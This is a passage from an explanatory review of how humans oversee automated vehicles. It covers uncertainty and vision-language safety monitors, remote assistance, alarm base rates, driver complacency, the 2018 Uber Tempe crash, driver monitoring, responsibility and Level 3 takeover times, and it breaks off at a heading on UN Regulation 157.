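The best threshold was 10, equivalent to an average gap of about 3.3 degrees for one second. The researchers tested it on 6,500 disengagements, some started by drivers and some by Autopilot. They took equal numbers of short clips from around disengagements and from other driving, and the method classified 90.4 per cent of them correctly. They also installed the method in a Tesla, where it took less than 200 milliseconds to go from camera image to warning screen.

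The two systems were less independent than they sound, because the researchers trained their network on 420 hours of Autopilot's driving and treated its lane keeping as correct. They also compared only the systems' steering. If a truck is straight ahead and neither system detects it, both will keep the wheel straight and the comparison will show no disagreement.

Their second experiment shows how often two systems can share an error. They ran two well-known image classifiers on 50,000 photographs and assumed that a person would correctly label every picture on which the classifiers disagreed. This cut the main classifier's error rate from 25.2 to 10.7 per cent. On the remaining 10.7 per cent of photographs, both classifiers gave the same wrong answer, so the system would not have asked a person for help. Software engineers found the same problem of shared failures in the 1980s.

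A vision–language model, which is trained on large collections of images and text and can answer questions about a picture, should make a more independent second observer. *VLM-CASE* (2026) argues that such models encode broad knowledge of the world that specialised driving networks lack, including knowledge relevant to rare situations. A model trained on text about overturned trucks may recognise one even if no driving dataset contains one.

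Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in a simulator. They drew the car's planned path on the image from its front camera and asked a model whether the path was safe. Used this way, the models did badly. Qwen flagged 4.6 per cent of the frames in which the path led to a collision, and Cosmos flagged 39.1 per cent.

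The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's features just before it gave its answer. They set thresholds meant to miss no more than 10 per cent of unsafe paths, using examples with known outcomes and giving more weight to those that resembled the current scene. The two monitors now caught 89.6 and 88.4 per cent of unsafe frames, so the features evidently contained information about danger that was missing from the models' own answers. But the monitors also flagged 51.8 and 44.5 per cent of safe frames.

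Those results come from two fairly small models with no special training for driving, so stronger ones may do better. The 10 per cent target is only reliable if new scenes resemble the examples used to set the threshold, and all the scenes here involved hard braking, pedestrians on the road or walls. Speed is another obstacle. Qiu et al. (2026), in *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling*, consider large vision–language models too slow for continuous monitoring of drivers, so they use a compact, always-on model with the large one as an optional check. The same arrangement could make sense for watching the road, but the compact model would have to detect when the large one is needed.

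### Rules that require confirmation

Under a fixed rule, the vehicle needs a human's approval in a particular situation or for a particular manoeuvre, however confident its software is. In February and March 2026, seven companies described their remote assistance to US Senator Edward Markey. Aurora's driverless trucks send a request when, for example, they meet an unusual road closure (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility says its remote staff suggest or approve driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. When one of Motional's cars meets odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends a remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace.

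Companies can narrow these rules as the software improves. According to Motional's reply, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022, but better lane changing and avoidance have cut that share to about 6 per cent.

Waymo's reply describes a more cautious policy. Its cars send a request in ambiguous situations even when they could proceed with confidence, and they keep driving while they wait. The car resolves the vast majority of these questions before anybody answers, so needless requests usually do little harm. But one event can trigger the same rule in many cars at once, as happened with Waymo's confirmation requests during a power cut in San Francisco.

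Rules still depend on perception. A rule about overturned trucks does nothing if the car doesn't recognise the truck. Someone also has to think of a situation before writing a rule for it. The lidar study by Adee and colleagues also models how miss rates vary with conditions such as weather and blocked views. A developer could turn those results into rules for asking for help, but the method covers only conditions that experts have already identified.

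### Where to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold for a score catches more hazards and sends more needless requests. The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the probability that the machine is about to fail, and a human would prevent the harm, a request is worth sending when:

*p* × cost of a missed hazard > (1 − *p*) × cost of a needless request

If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as sending a needless request, the car should request help whenever the probability that it would otherwise miss a hazard exceeds about 0.1 per cent. About 999 in 1,000 requests sent at that threshold are needless, so a high rate of false alarms doesn't by itself mean that the threshold is badly set.

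It does matter for the people who receive them. Let *f* be the share of moments that are hazardous, *s* the trigger's sensitivity (the share of hazards it flags) and *c* its specificity (the share of safe moments it correctly passes over). Out of *N* moments, *N* × *f* × *s* produce true alarms and *N* × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *c*) produce false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives:

share of alarms that are true = *f* × *s* / [*f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *c*)]

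The test by Marques and colleagues had 2,489 unsafe frames and 12,832 safe ones, so 16.2 per cent of the frames were unsafe (*f*). With the Qwen model, the system raised an alarm for 89.6 per cent of the unsafe frames (*s*) and correctly raised none for 48.2 per cent of the safe ones (*c*). That makes about 2,230 true alarms and 6,650 false ones, so 25 per cent of the alarms were true.

Unsafe frames are much rarer on real roads than in this test. If 1 frame in 10,000 were unsafe, there would still be one every 17 minutes at ten frames a second. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only 1 alarm in about 5,800 would be true. The table applies the formula to four versions of the Qwen monitor.

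| Version of the monitor | Unsafe frames flagged | Safe frames flagged | True alarms in the test | True alarms if 1 frame in 10,000 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's plain answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 75% | 1 in 650 |
| Calibrated with one threshold for both answers | 70.9% | 15.4% | 47% | 1 in 2,200 |
| Full method | 89.6% | 51.8% | 25% | 1 in 5,800 |
| Full method without the trained classifier | 99.2% | 95.6% | 17% | 1 in 9,600 |

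The last version catches nearly everything because it raises an alarm nearly all the time. Successive frames look alike, so a person would receive fewer separate alarms than these figures suggest, but most of them would still be false.

The same formula applies to the 90.4 per cent accuracy of *Arguing Machines*. The paper counts six seconds around each disengagement, so its 6,500 disengagements cover about 11 hours, or 2.6 per cent of the 420 hours of driving. If the method is right 90.4 per cent of the time both for clips with a disengagement and for clips without one, only about one alarm in five would be true in ordinary use. The formula also applies to alarms from a passenger's EEG.

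### Mistakes that produce no request

A better threshold for requesting help makes no difference if the uncertainty score never rises. When the detector misses a truck entirely, the system may have no uncertainty to measure and no rule to apply. The central difficulty with help on request is that it covers only the cases where the system registers uncertainty, so it misses confident mistakes.

Let *q* be the share of the machine's misses that trigger a request, and *r* the share of those requests that a human answers correctly and in time. Then:

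P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × (1 − *q* × *r*)

The machine in the earlier example misses 100 hazards in a million. If a fifth of those misses trigger a request and the human deals with 90 per cent of the requests, 82 hazards in a million still get past both. A perfect human would lower that only to 80. A large reduction would require raising *q*, the share of misses that trigger a request.

In practice *r* may be low too. Waymo says its cars receive remote advice on average within "a matter of seconds", while the predictor by Liang and colleagues gave about 1.4 seconds' warning of the failures it caught. Automatic braking could use that warning, and perhaps so could a driver who was already watching, but a remote assistant probably couldn't.

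Disengagement records contain evidence of errors that the vehicle did not detect. Zhao and colleagues distinguish passive disengagements, in which the vehicle detects a problem, from active ones, in which the safety driver steps in although the vehicle has detected nothing wrong. Whenever an active disengagement was justified, the vehicle had made a mistake without detecting it, so it would not have requested human help.

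The companies don't present remote help as a solution to errors that the driving software fails to detect. Waymo states that its requests for help aren't designed for real-time collision avoidance, and Aurora requires that its trucks stay safe even if nobody answers. Both use remote staff to clear up ambiguous situations and rely on the driving software to avoid crashes. Passengers in Tesla's robotaxis can also request help, so they can report an error the software missed if they notice it in time.

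### Ways to catch undetected errors

One option is for a person to watch each car all the time, so that getting help doesn't depend on a signal from the car. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. Giving each car its own observer would take dozens of times as many people whenever most of the fleet was on the road. The observers would also have to stay attentive through long stretches in which nothing went wrong.

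An independent checker could monitor the driving system instead. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one that predicts where each driving command would lead and rejects commands that would be unsafe or prevent the vehicle from completing its trip. When the researchers inserted faulty commands into a highway simulation, conventional checks on the vehicle's immediate safety did not detect faults that affected only the trip as a whole. The new checker improved the success rate, but its results also depended on having a good fallback for rejected commands.

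A checker also needs its own view of the road, because one that relies on the planner's list of objects will miss the same truck. Marques and colleagues used the camera image partly for this reason. A separate view requires more computing and perhaps more sensors, and it adds a second set of false alarms. *Vision and Language* (2026) finds that vision–language models can help in ambiguous scenes, but only if developers integrate them properly with the parts of the system that handle exact distances and shapes.

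Developers can also make the triggers more cautious by lowering thresholds or requiring confirmation for whole classes of situation. This raises *q* without a second system, and it does little harm where a car can keep driving safely while it waits. Where the car has to slow down or stop, each needless request delays passengers and adds to the risk of a rear-end collision. More requests also mean more staff or longer waits. A cautious trigger still needs a signal such as a slight rise in uncertainty or a closed lane, and there may be no such signal when the software treats an overturned truck as empty road.

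## The driver who must watch all the time

A person who watches the road continuously can in principle catch the system's confident mistakes, which trigger no request for help. Drivers of Level 2 cars and the safety drivers who supervise test vehicles are supposed to do this.

### Five steps to a correction

To avoid an overturned truck, a supervising driver has to look at the road, notice the truck, understand that the car isn't going to avoid it, decide to intervene, and then brake or steer. Failing at any step is enough for a crash:

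P(correction in time) = P(look) × P(notice) × P(understand) × P(decide) × P(act)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If each is 90 per cent, the driver corrects only 59 per cent of the car's errors.

A person supervising an automated car has to predict what the car will do. Someone driving manually barely needs this step, because they know that nobody else is going to brake. The easiest way for a supervisor to find out what the car will do is to wait and see, but waiting uses up the time available to act.

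The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this kind of work gets harder as machines improve. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask them to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill, yet they need it most when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also drew on vigilance research from the 1940s, which found that even motivated people's attention slips after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens.

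A related problem is *complacency*, which means paying too little attention to a machine because it has rarely failed. It can affect even someone who is wide awake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed the research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). People are worse at detecting failures in systems that fail less often, and the agency concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

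Supervising an automated car can make a driver worse at all five steps. A driver whose car has handled every situation for months has less reason to look up from a phone, and may be thinking about something else when they do. The car's record also gives them reason to expect that it will cope this time. If they decide to act, their hands may be in their lap. In a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people supervising the car made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, than people driving manually. Most of the manual drivers responded to hazards before they had to.

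Aircraft pilots also supervise automation, but they usually have longer to sort out a problem. When something appears in front of a car, the driver has about one second, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner said in Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*.

Whether complacency makes better automation more dangerous depends on what share of errors the driver corrected before the software improved. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous errors in a million situations and its driver corrects 90 per cent of them, so 10 get through. An improved version makes only 10 errors, so even if the driver stops watching altogether, the result is still 10. But a driver who had been correcting 99 per cent would have let only one error through, so for that driver the better software combined with total inattention would be ten times as dangerous.

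### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

Keeping the driver's eyes on the road fixes only the first step. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars tested what happens after that in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). The main result concerns 76 of those drivers. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later timed their reactions from video (*Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, 2021).

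A member of the research team drove the Volvo from the back seat, so that to the participants at the wheel it appeared to steer, accelerate and brake by itself almost perfectly. The researchers had told the participants that the automation had limits, including objects in the lane, and that they had to supervise it throughout. Sixty of the 76 learned this in classroom training and the rest from written instructions. Anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder.

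For 30 minutes the Volvo followed another car at up to 70 km/h without a problem. Then it came over a crest, and a stationary obstacle appeared about 206 metres ahead, 11 seconds away. The obstacle was an inflatable car for some drivers and a garbage bag for others. The car in front soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane, revealing it about three seconds ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

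Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the obstacle. They were looking at the road, and almost all participants kept their eyes on it for the last two seconds. Holding the wheel made no clear difference either. Of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on it, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to let go. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, around half never steered, and none braked.

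Trust did make a difference. Afterwards, the drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. The two groups first showed surprise at about the same time, 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the low-trust drivers typically began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h.

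Most of the failures therefore seem to have come at the third step, understanding that the car would not act. Of those who crashed, 95 per cent said they had expected the car to do something, despite having been told otherwise. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that this expectation changes how a driver interprets the view ahead. An obstacle looks larger as the car approaches it, and in manual driving that growth prompts the driver to brake. A driver who expects the car to brake will tolerate more growth before concluding that something is wrong, and by then there may be too little time to avoid the obstacle.

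This explanation is open to doubt. The drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle has an obvious reason to say they trusted the car. They were on a test track with no other traffic and two researchers in the back, so some may have doubted that they were in danger. Attention also mattered, because 70 per cent of those who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour.

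Lack of driving skill is an unlikely cause, though. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) reports that nobody crashed when an automated system asked the driver to take over before the same event.

Similar crashes happen on public roads. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a December 2022 crash in which a Level 2 car hit an engineering vehicle in a construction zone on a straight, well-lit expressway. The paper attributes the crash partly to the driver's over-reliance on the system, which gave no warning. Unlike the Volvo drivers, this driver may have been looking elsewhere.

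### Autopilot drivers who stayed alert

A study of real driving was much more reassuring. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, by Lex Fridman's group at MIT, used cameras and vehicle data to follow people driving Teslas in ordinary traffic, with Autopilot on for 34.8 per cent of their miles. Analysts reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations", in which something could have gone wrong. They judged that the driver had responded in time, or ahead of time, in every one. According to a breakdown by Rei in *MIT Study*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, drivers prevented the problem from developing in about 91 per cent of cases.

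With no failures in 8,729 cases, we could be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate was below about 1 in 2,900 if the cases were independent and typical. But the cases came from disengagements, which leave out any hazard that a driver overlooked and got past by luck. The study is therefore good evidence that drivers who took over usually did so in good time, but much weaker evidence about how many hazards drivers never noticed.

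The drivers also had a lot of practice. Rei gives a total of 323,384 miles, of which about 112,500 would have been on Autopilot, so a tricky situation came up roughly every 13 miles. These drivers had learned where the system struggled, while Volvo's participants had just spent half an hour with a system that made no mistakes. The MIT researchers suggested that Autopilot's flaws may have helped keep people alert, as Edward Niedermeyer notes in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. If they are right, the two studies are compatible, and drivers should become less vigilant as the software improves.

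Niedermeyer, a critic of Tesla who discloses that Fridman blocked him on Twitter, also objects to the choice of drivers. The researchers recruited many of the owners through Tesla forums and similar channels. People who borrowed an MIT car went through background checks and had more training than a normal buyer. Both groups knew cameras were recording them, so they may have driven more carefully than usual. The data contained no crashes, so the study could not compare drivers who crashed with those who didn't.

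A later MIT study measured where drivers looked. According to *important issue with teslas autopilot* (2021), 22 per cent of glances away from the road lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4 per cent with it off. Most of those glances with Autopilot on were at the car's large central screen. At 110 km/h a car travels 61 metres in two seconds, and a driver who looks away for that long can't notice a hazard that appears in that time, though on an empty road there may be none to miss.

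### The crash in Tempe

Safety drivers have more training than Tesla owners, and supervising the car is their job. That was not enough in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. One employee, titled "vehicle operator", sat at the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and its inward-facing camera.

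| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her and labels her "other", not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Changes the label to "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
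| 2.6 | Changes the label to "bicycle", then predicts travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other", partly in the car's path; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; steering round it is no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking begins | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
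| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

This appears to be the 2018 crash that the Tsinghua University researchers blame on gaps in training data. The NTSB's account points more to the software's design. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving towards the car's lane. Uber's engineers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

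The software registered something on the road 5.6 seconds before impact. Its repeated changes of label were a sign of uncertainty that engineers could have used to alert the operator, but she heard nothing until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. During that second, the design relied on her to recognise the emergency but gave her no signal that it had begun.

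She was in no position to do so. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked there 23 times in about the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

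Earlier in the same trip, the system had sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the driver took control three seconds later. So she could respond to an alert, but she wasn't watching for a danger that came without one. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, conditions that strongly favor complacency.

Uber had also removed other protections. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was driving, because Uber's radar and the Volvo's could interfere with each other. In simulations by Volvo, the automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the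 woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Supervisors could have seen the phone use in the inward-facing camera's recordings, but they seldom reviewed them. They had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in the roughly ten months up to February 2018, so the company knew about the problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos, and she had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager.

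The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. When Uber resumed tests on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, left Volvo's automatic braking on and stopped suppressing its own. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

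### Monitoring the driver

Ordinary Level 2 cars have no supervisor to review recordings, so manufacturers automate the checks on the driver's attention. A sensor can detect slight turns of the steering wheel, or a camera can track the driver's head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives reminders, then stronger warnings. Some models then slow down and lock the driver out of the driver-assistance system.

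The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, worked with MIT to study how drivers adapt to partial automation. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that people were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

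IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two later month-long studies. One followed three groups of drivers using versions of Pilot Assist, and all three were more distracted with the system on. Drivers in one group were doing something else for more than 30 per cent of the time they used it. In the other study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla, and many soon learned when its reminders to pay attention would come. Malay Mail (2024) reported that they responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel.

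A nudge on the steering wheel shows that the driver can touch it, but not that the driver is watching the road. One Tesla owner interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described occasionally forgetting "to do the nudging" while listening to music or talking on the phone, as though nudging were a separate task from watching the road.

In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). Only one, a Lexus system, earned an acceptable rating. Two were marginal and 11 were poor.

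Cameras should be better than wheel sensors at keeping drivers' eyes on the road. A system that had reacted to the Tempe operator's five-second glance away from the road might have made her look up in time. But in the Volvo experiment, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel, and more than a quarter still crashed. A camera can't reliably detect whether a driver who is looking at an obstacle expects the car to brake for it.

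Victor and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should either build a system that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is still driving. Another option is for the person to drive and the automation to take over only when a camera detects distraction. Nobody would then have to monitor a machine for hours, but drivers would lose most of the convenience that people buy these systems for.

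### Crash records and investigations

IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash and insurance records that drivers with a Level 2 system have fewer crashes than drivers with ordinary safety features. Its president compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats. The clearest data came from BMW and Nissan models that had been on the road for several years.

The Nissan results show how easily such comparisons can mislead. *Convenience or safety system?* compared Nissan Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with Rogues that had automatic emergency braking alone. The cars with ProPILOT had 26 per cent fewer rear-end crashes on motorways and similar roads, but they also had 43 per cent fewer on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where people would rarely switch the system on. Something other than the automation must therefore explain much of the difference. One possible factor is headlights,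 which were generally better on the cars with ProPILOT.

These studies don't show that partial automation causes crashes. They compared cars by their equipment, without knowing whether the system was on at the time. The car models are also now old, and a newer system such as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) could have a better or worse record.

US regulators have treated weak supervision as a safety defect. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on the driver. The following April, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation of Autopilot, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It also opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked. In October 2024 it began investigating Full Self-Driving crashes in poor visibility, and a year later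 it opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the same system had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. In the Full Self-Driving cases, the regulator has to consider both the software's errors and whether a supervising driver had a realistic chance to correct them.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

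The Tempe case partly fits this description. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the next year prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Nobody else faced criminal charges.

But she did have some control. She could have left the phone alone, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to react. Elish's argument is stronger for the Volvo participants, who looked at the road as instructed and crashed anyway. On a public road, the law would normally have held them responsible as the drivers. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports that safety investigators have pointed out after several crashes that companies can foresee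 much of the inattention. A company that relies on constant vigilance, despite research showing that people are bad at it, bears some responsibility for the result.

Work on *meaningful human control* tries to say how much responsibility each person should bear. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, start from the principle that nobody should be responsible for something they could not control or did not understand. They point out that manufacturers and the law often expect drivers to exert control that they can't in fact exert in an emergency. A system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

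- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to relevant human reasons, such as the wish not to injure anyone.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

That person could be the driver, a designer or somebody in a control centre. Uber's car failed the tracking condition when it held back its brakes with a person in its path. Tracing leads to the operator, who had trained for the role, and to the engineers and managers who chose to depend on her. On this view, her distraction and the company's failings don't excuse each other.

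These conditions are difficult to check in practice. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, studied them through simulator experiments and the accounts of people who use partly automated cars. Data on how the driver and car behave can capture some aspects of tracking, but behaviour alone can't establish tracing. For example, a camera can record where drivers look, but it can't show whether they understand that braking is up to them.

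Suryana also proposes that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. The Volvo results are consistent with this, because none of the drivers who distrusted the car hit the obstacle. This is difficult for manufacturers, because every improvement to the software gives drivers more reason to trust it.

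## The driver who is called back

Level 3 automation relieves the driver of monitoring the road, a task people do badly. The driver may read or watch a film until the system sends a request to take over, but must then go from being distracted to driving within seconds.

Some evidence suggests this is a good exchange, since nobody crashed on Volvo's test track when the car asked the driver to take over before the obstacle. But a driver who is reading a book can't correct an error the car hasn't detected, so safety depends on the car detecting the problem and asking the driver to take over early enough.

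### From request to stable control

Suppose a Level 3 car detects an overturned truck ahead and can't find a way past. The takeover then goes roughly like this:

1. The car sends a request, such as a sound with a message on the display.
2. The driver looks up from a phone to the road.
3. The driver puts the phone down, takes hold of the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals.
4. The driver works out what is going on: a truck on its side, a man near the median, a car coming up in the next lane.
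5. The driver brakes or steers.
6. The driver steadies the car in a suitable lane, at a suitable speed, and goes on driving.

People don't always keep to this order. A startled driver may brake at once and look for the reason afterwards.

Most research measures *takeover time*, which runs from the request (or from the critical event, if there is no request) to the driver's first action. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) explains that a number of experiments stop the clock when the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10 per cent of the way. The clock therefore stops at step 5 even if the driver has skipped step 4, so a driver who swerves into an occupied lane after one second is recorded as having a short takeover time.

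The time a driver takes to reach a sound decision is harder to measure, and researchers have no standard method. They can record things such as how hard the driver braked or how close the car came to hitting something. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. So a short takeover time can be a sign of a dangerous response.

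### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues collected 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each experimental condition. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown and so had little need to hurry.

The researchers also looked at experiments that changed one thing at a time. The table gives the average change in takeover time for each comparison.

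| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, rather than less | +1.35 s | Six or more studies |
| Holding a device, rather than not | +1.33 s | Six or more studies |
| Second takeover, rather than the first | −1.00 s | Six or more studies |
| A request, rather than none | −0.58 s | Six or more studies |
| A hands-free visual task, rather than no task | +0.29 s | Six or more studies |
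| Sound or vibration, rather than a visual request only | −1.41 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than alert | +1.19 s | Five or fewer studies |
| A request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Other traffic nearby, rather than none | +0.49 s | Five or fewer studies |

The first row shows that drivers take longer to respond when they have more time, because they check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they act. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern. Drivers with three seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with seven took 3.04. The figure of 2.72 seconds is a poor guide to how fast people *can* respond because it includes both drivers who were rushing and drivers who had no reason to.

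*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts side tasks by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. In the main statistical model from a separate analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers were slower to take over when the task was visual or when they were holding a device, while listening and mental effort made no clear difference. Holding a device matters because drivers have to move their arms back to the wheel, which another study led by Zhang found takes longer than perceiving the request and processing it. A film on the dashboard should therefore be safer than the same film on a handheld phone.

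Age had no clear effect, even in experiments that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older people have slower reactions, but they may be more cautious and take over sooner than they need to.

A carmaker cannot use these averages to decide how much warning is enough, because the drivers who crash will be the slow ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of slow responses. Half of all drivers respond within 2.5 seconds, and the natural logarithm of the times has a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is then about 2.8 seconds, close to the real figure, but 8 per cent of drivers need more than five seconds and about 1 in 360 need more than ten.

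The real tail of slow takeovers could be thicker or thinner than that. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had more variation between drivers (a correlation of 0.82), so the average gives some indication of how slow the slowest drivers are. They still warn against using their results to decide how much warning time is safe. The worst cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, may fall far outside the data.

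### What the experiments leave out

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Participants can't get hurt in a simulator, which may make them slower to respond than they would be on a road. Response times weren't significantly different in more realistic simulators, but this is only mildly reassuring, since people in even the most realistic simulator know they are safe. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of the effects probably carries over to real roads, even if the exact times don't.

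The experiments also make drivers look faster than they would be in ordinary use. In 92 of the studies, the same people went through several conditions, and drivers respond about a second faster the second time. But an owner might get the first urgent request months after buying the car. The averages also leave out participants who never responded.

Many studies also didn't record how drowsy the drivers were or how long the automation had been running. A person who has just arrived at a laboratory and expects something to happen poorly represents a driver two hours into a motorway journey.

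### How far the car travels in the meantime

At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres every second. In 2.72 seconds it travels about 98 metres, and in ten seconds 361 metres. Holding a phone adds 1.33 seconds, or another 48 metres.

If the driver never responds, the car also needs room to stop. The stopping distance is *v*² / (2*a*), where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *a* is the deceleration. The table is for a car that keeps its speed for ten seconds after the request, then brakes at a moderate 4 m/s².

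| Speed | Distance in 2.72 s | Distance in 10 s | Stopping distance | 10 s plus stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 45 m | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 72 m | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 98 m | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

A map can give half a kilometre of notice before a motorway exit, but not before a truck that overturned a few minutes ago. Suppose the car's sensors first detect the truck at 140 metres, the cutoff range in Adee and colleagues' lidar study. At 130 km/h, the car would reach it in 3.9 seconds. A driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to take over would have 42 metres left, and stopping in that distance would require a deceleration of over 15 m/s². Ordinary tyres on dry asphalt allow roughly 8 to 10 m/s². The driver might still steer round the truck if the next lane was free and there was time to check it.

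The car itself could stop within those 140 metres by braking hard immediately. It therefore has to handle hazards that appear late on its own, because asking the driver first uses up distance it needs for braking. A takeover is useful for limits the system can detect well ahead, such as worsening weather or the end of its permitted road.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

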